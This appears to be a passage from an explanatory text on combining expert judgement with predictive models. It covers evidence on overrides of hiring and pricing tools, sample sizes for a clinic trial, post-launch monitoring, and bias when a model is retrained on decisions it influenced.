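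Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still override the test's recommendation. Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants. Those who overrode the test more often had workers who left sooner, on average. If they had overridden it because they knew something useful, their workers should have stayed longer. As with the judges, a few managers could still have had good judgement despite this average, and an employer may care about more than how long people stay.

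A company can measure the value of overrides more directly by randomly choosing which decisions managers may change. The difference in profit then shows what their changes are worth, without anyone having to guess what would have happened in each case. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car-parts retailer on merchants' power to override a data-driven tool. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two experiments to measure the commercial effect of managers' price changes at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms price most products.

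The company should also look at new and old products separately. A model that learns from past sales has plenty of data on an old product but very little on a new one, where a merchant may know that a popular car has just started using the part. Suppose merchants make 100 overrides on new products, each gaining $20, and 400 on old products, each losing $10. Together they lose $2,000, so a manager who saw only the total might ban all overrides. Banning them only for old products would leave a gain of $2,000.

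### How many patients a test needs

The clinic's best simple arrangement, with the doctor deciding for profile A and the model for profile B, raises survival from the model's 0.75 to 0.795. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 1,360 patients per group, or about 4,080 if the clinic also wants a group of the same size for the doctor alone.

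A test can be much smaller if it includes only patients for whom the two arrangements differ. The model decides for profile B patients under both arrangements, so including them only adds noise. If the model treats everyone in profile A, the arrangements differ only for the profile A patients whom the doctor would not treat.

| Patients in the test | Survival rates compared | Patients per group | Patients the clinic must see |
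|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.75 and 0.795 | 1,360 | 2,720 |
| Profile A | 0.70 and 0.79 | 365 | 1,460 |
| Profile A, doctor would not treat | 0.64 and 0.82 | 92 | 740 |

For the smallest test, the doctor has to state an intended action before the patient is randomly assigned to a group. This test also does the least harm, with about 17 more patients dying in its worse group than would have died in the better one, compared with about 61 in the largest test. The clinic should still plan to stop early if the results become clear. If several doctors take part, the test will need more patients, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

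The clinic should also choose its benchmark before the test. If the doctor and the model were equally good, whichever looked better in groups of 1,360 would, on average, appear about 0.7 percentage points better than it was. Using that inflated score as the benchmark would make the combination look worse than it is.

### Monitoring after the launch

A successful trial shows that the combination worked with a particular model, staff and set of patients, all of which can change. An organisation can take four steps to keep checking whether it still works.

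1. Keep a random share of cases in which the expert decides without advice. Chance should choose them, because experts might keep the easy ones for themselves.
2. For every case, record the expert's intended action, the model's version and output, the final decision, the reason for any override and the outcome.
3. Check regularly whether overrides still pay, for each expert and each common reason. Where either choice is acceptable, tossing a coin between the expert's choice and the model's gives the clearest answer.
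4. Repeat the three-way comparison when the model, its inputs, the staff or the kind of case changes.

The first step takes many cases. If the clinic leaves one patient in twenty to the doctor alone, it needs about 12,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.745 and 0.795. With an even split, it would need about 2,200. A large hospital can continuously withhold advice in a small share of cases, while a small clinic would do better to run a short trial occasionally.

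The third step can produce false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 doctors whose overrides make no difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it should expect one of them to look unusually good or bad by chance. The hospital should check any surprising result on new cases before changing what that doctor is allowed to do.

Staff can also use the recorded reasons to find information the model lacks. If the clinic's doctor keeps giving the same bedside sign as the reason for an override, staff can start recording it. A model that learned to use the sign could then outperform the doctor in profile A, 0.85 to 0.79, and leaving those patients to the doctor would mean 30 more deaths per thousand patients at the clinic. The combined system therefore needs a new test whenever the model gets new inputs, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

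### Retraining on decisions the model influenced

Developers often retrain a model on recent records, but if experts saw the model's advice, those records partly reflect that advice. Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses and gets 80 right. Doctors accept 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. If the developer treats the doctors' final diagnoses as the truth, the model appears to be right 88% of the time. Retraining on these diagnoses also reinforces 12 of the model's mistakes.

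Recording real outcomes instead of opinions doesn't always solve the problem. D'Amour describes working with a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for the loans its officers approved. Suppose a model wrongly labels 100 good applicants as bad risks. Officers who don't see the model's advice approve 60 of them, and the repayments reveal 60 of the model's errors. If the officers do see the advice, they approve only 20, so the records reveal only 20 errors. The model looks more accurate because officers who follow its advice reject applicants who would have repaid.

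In the clinic, the doctor's correct overrides can make the model's bad advice look sound. If the model recommends treating nobody in profile A, and the doctor follows this only for patients who seem not to need treatment, the new records will show the same misleading 82% survival as the old files. A developer might present that figure as the result of following the model.

The cases without advice are the best protection against these errors, because the model did not influence the decisions. They still have selective labels and hidden confounding, so the methods for learning from old records apply to them too. Where possible, diagnoses should come from an independent source, such as a biopsy. If there are too few cases without advice to train a new model, the developer can train on the other records and keep these cases for testing.
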